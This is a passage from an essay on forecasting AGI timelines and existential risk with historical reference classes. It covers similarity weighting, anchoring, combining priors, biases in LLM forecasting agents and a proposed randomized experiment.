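Another approach keeps all the cases but gives more weight to the most similar ones. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested two versions in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012). In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class worked better than a few cases familiar to the decision maker. In a study of film revenues, forecasts that used similarity ratings were better than those of standard regression models.

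Lovallo describes the film study in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers chose 40 earlier films by genre, actors and story line. Participants looked at a poster and a line or two about a new film, then rated its similarity to the earlier ones, in return for a free cinema ticket. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual predictors, such as budget, the average error was 25%. A studio head told Lovallo that his own forecasts were off by 100% on average and that he had never used more than two comparison films. (His figure was probably loose. His examples were films expected to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, which are errors of half the forecast.)

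McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. A group there built a step-by-step forecast for an investment and expected a return of about 50%. It then looked at similar investments and found that its forecast was more than double their return. Only the investment's eventual return could show which estimate was closer.

In its simplest form, a similarity-weighted forecast is an average:

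forecast = (s₁ × y₁ + s₂ × y₂ + … ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … )

Here y is the outcome of each past case and s is its similarity to the new one. Davidson's supplement gives 15 years for the atomic bomb, 80 for electrification and 148 for steam. Suppose one forecaster rates their similarity to AI at 6, 3 and 1, and another rates them at 1, 3 and 6:

first forecaster: (6 × 15 + 3 × 80 + 1 × 148) / 10 ≈ 48 years

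second forecaster: (1 × 15 + 3 × 80 + 6 × 148) / 10 ≈ 114 years

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the first forecaster would have expected AGI in 2004, and the second expects it in 2070. Both used all three episodes, so neither depends on a single comparison, but the difference in their ratings still puts their dates 66 years apart.

Similarity ratings work for films because people have seen many of them and because a researcher can check whether films that viewers consider alike earn similar amounts. Nobody can do this check for AI. Yet in *Deciding How to Decide*, Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) recommend learning from past cases especially when executives don't understand what leads to success and can't predict the range of outcomes. For example, they suggest that McDonald's look at tobacco, gambling and firearms companies when deciding how to respond to public concern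 about obesity. AI forecasting fits their description well, but someone who doesn't know what causes the outcome also has little basis for deciding which similarities matter.

Lovallo's advice on procedure is more useful. He tells teams to agree on the cases before anyone sees the result, so that they can't replace the cases if they dislike it. This would prevent some reference class tennis, but it would be less effective for AI than for films, because everyone in the debate already knows how historical cases such as the extinction of the mammoths turned out.

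### Arguing against the first comparison

A forecaster who has already started from one episode can look for reasons why it is a bad guide, which psychologists call considering the opposite. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this technique on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter showed each expert a ten-year-old Opel and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000. He then asked half the experts what argued against the price they had heard, on the pretext that a friend had found it too high or too low.

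| | Average estimate after 2,800 marks | Average estimate after 5,000 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Arguments against the price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The arguments reduced the anchoring index from about 0.47 (1,043/2,200) to about 0.16 (347/2,200). That is impressive, since earlier researchers had found that even explicit warnings about anchoring didn't help.

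A second experiment suggests that arguing against an anchor can overcorrect for it. The researchers asked 31 students about two political events, including whether Helmut Kohl would win the next German election. They gave each student an anchor of 20% for one event and 80% for the other, and described both numbers as random. For each event, some students then listed three arguments that it would happen, and others listed three that it wouldn't. The anchors moved the average estimate by 0.65 standard deviations, and the arguments moved it by 0.97. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave estimates below the overall average, so their arguments had more than cancelled the anchor.

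Listing arguments against an estimate can shift it in the direction they point, even when there is no bias to correct. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that this technique, called considering the opposite, can distort a judgment that was accurate to begin with. If a forecaster who starts from electricity lists the ways AI could spread faster, her timeline will probably get shorter even if she had given electricity the right weight. She would do better to argue against every comparison she is considering, including those that support the conclusion she prefers.

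### Three priors and two averages

Suppose a forecaster wants a prior for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She decides that past technology waves suggest 0.1%, nuclear history suggests 2%, and the arrival of humans suggests 10% (all three numbers are invented). With weights w that add up to 1, she can average the probabilities:

p = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + w₃ × p₃

Or she can turn each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), and take their weighted geometric mean:

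odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × o₃^w₃, and then p = odds/(1 + odds)

With equal weights, the two calculations are:

arithmetic: (0.1% + 2% + 10%)/3 ≈ 4.0%

geometric: (0.001001 × 0.0204 × 0.1111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0131, or about 1.3%

Changing the weights moves both results:

| Weight on technology waves, nuclear history and human arrival | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.7% | 0.39% |
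| Equal | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 6.6% | 4.0% |

The highest result is about 17 times the lowest, although every row uses the same three priors. The priors themselves differ a hundredfold, so combining them does reduce the effect of choosing one episode. But the forecaster still has to choose the weights, and her reasons for thinking AI is more like a new species than like electricity are already in dispute.

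She also has to choose which kind of average to use, as Freitas-Groff did, and people who combine forecasts disagree about which should be the default. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The geometric mean has often done slightly better on past forecasting questions, but those tests mostly combined forecasts from people who had each considered all their evidence, while a base rate from a single reference class leaves out most of the evidence.

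The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the smallest number. If the forecaster lowers the prior from technology waves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the equally weighted arithmetic mean stays at 4.0%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.3% to 0.28%. Few people could say which of those two priors better describes the history of technology. Both means also depend on how she divides the comparisons into classes. If she splits the arrival of humans into the loss of large animals and the loss of other human species, gives each 10%, and weights all four classes equally, the arithmetic mean rises to 5.5% and the geometric mean to 2.2%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

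A forecaster can at least publish the priors, weights and method, so that a critic can change one and see how much the forecast changes. In this example, a critic who wants an arithmetic mean below 1% must give human arrival less than 10% of the weight, however the rest is divided.

### Whether AI forecasters escape the problem

A language model may depend on a single comparison even though it has read about far more episodes than any person. In Stevanović's experiment, a short biography was enough to change which decade a model compared with 2021. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes a related failure in forecasting agents that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

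One question was whether the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and the end of 2025. The EU had amended them in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment in both of its runs. The EU made no further amendment that year, because the September changes had been a comprehensive package timed for a legal deadline in October and left little to amend. The agent had found this information and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed a pause because that "contradicts established patterns".

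The same agent gave a 25% chance that turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million, because no mayoral election had done so since 2001. Turnout was 2.2 million. The agent also gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, after a drop of 6.5% in five days. The peso rallied after an election and ended about 5% down. The agent had extended a very short trend, although it had noted that the election was six days away and that the governing side was leading. In both the Iran and peso cases, it had information about why the pattern might break but gave it too little weight.

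FutureSearch found these examples by looking through failed forecasts, which helps identify a kind of error but is a poor way to measure how common it is. Some forecasts made with 95% confidence should fail even when the forecaster is well calibrated. The author reports seeing this error more often than its reverse but gives no count, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, a forecaster who asks an agent about AI in 2040 should check which regularity the agent is relying on and whether the agent's own research mentions a reason for that regularity to end.

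Asking several models is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by now, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of r, their average is about as useful as that of this many independent forecasters:

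n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market made up of them was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how much the models share a bias. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0. By this measure, three forecasters who all sensibly say 50% for a series of coin flips would have perfectly correlated errors. He compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but the measure still mixes shared mistakes with the unpredictability of the events themselves.

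The models may also have learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters already erred on much the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). If the models did learn their biases this way, a person who consults one to avoid relying on a favourite comparison may get the same comparison back.

AI advice can still be useful. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Two of the assistants were based on a leading model. One was designed to forecast well, and the other was instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both improved people's accuracy, by 24% to 28%, compared with a weaker assistant that gave no numerical predictions. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the first improved accuracy by 41% and the second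 by 29%. They found no consistent sign that the assistants made people's forecasts more alike.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

None of these methods reveals how far a historical episode moves the forecasts of people who know a lot about AI. An experiment with random assignment could, and it might run as follows:

1. Every participant reads the same fact sheet about past technology waves, nuclear history, pandemics and the arrival of humans, passes a short quiz on it, and then makes a first set of forecasts.
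2. A month later, a computer randomly assigns each participant one of the four histories or none, and the participants know that the choice is random. Those with a history spend twenty minutes writing about how it resembles AI and how it differs, using only the fact sheet. The others summarise an article on an unrelated subject.
3. Everyone answers the same forecasting questions again.
4. Three months later, everyone answers once more without any new reading. They then read about all four histories, in a random order, and answer a last time.

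The first question would be by what year AGI has a 50% chance of existing, under the expert panel's definition. The second would be how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the third would be how likely that is if AGI exists by 2040. Without the third question, an episode that only led respondents to expect AGI sooner could appear to have made them think AI was more dangerous.

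For the risk questions, the measure would be the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), compared with the group that had no episode:

effect = average change in the episode group − average change in the no-episode group

If the nuclear group moved from 2% to 4% while the no-episode group stayed at 2%, the effect would be ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 0.71, meaning the odds had roughly doubled. A move from 0.01% to 0.02% is about as large in log-odds, but only 0.01 percentage points. Log-odds are undefined at zero, so the researchers would need to set a minimum answer in advance. They should also leave out any list of comparison risks, because it could anchor the answers too. For the timeline question, they would compare changes in each group's median year, because some people will answer "never".

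The fact sheet controls for new information. Spiro faced a similar problem in studying whether language models had influenced human forecasters. Forecasts on the website Metaculus had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release, but most of that movement disappeared once he allowed for people learning the truth over time. That adjustment requires known answers, which questions about transformative AI don't yet have, so the experiment has to give everyone the same facts first. Anything participants learn from the sheet then affects their first forecasts, which they make before seeing different historical episodes.

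Spiro's study also had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so finding nothing told him little. Suppose forecasts of AI risk have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and that people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8 (both figures are guesses). Using the first answers to reduce the noise, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds is:

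2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² × (1 − 0.8²) / (ln 2)² ≈ 47

Allowing for four comparisons with the no-episode group raises this to about 67 people per group, or 335 in all. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both years, so it would need about 70 more. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.08 standard deviations that Ghilani and colleagues found would take nearly 900 people per group. But an effect that small would change the odds by only about 17%, whereas the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold.

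The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The groups give the same answers. | A brief reminder has little effect on informed forecasters. Comparisons they have believed for years could still matter. |
| All four episode groups move in the same direction by the same amount. | Thinking about history changes the forecast, and the choice of episode doesn't. |
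| The groups differ at first but not three months later. | The episode temporarily changed what people had in mind. |
| The groups still differ after three months, but agree after everyone has read all four histories. | People had relied too heavily on one episode, and considering the others corrects this. |
| The final answers depend on which history people read first. | The order affects the forecast, which is a clear error. |
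| Risk forecasts differ, but not when everyone assumes AGI by 2040. | The episodes mostly changed how soon people expect AGI. |

Researchers could try out the materials cheaply on language models. A model starts each new session with no memory of the last, so unlike a person, the same model can be in all five groups. The results would apply to people only to the extent that models and people make the same mistakes, but they could show whether any of the four texts is so unbalanced that it needs rewriting before several hundred experts read it.
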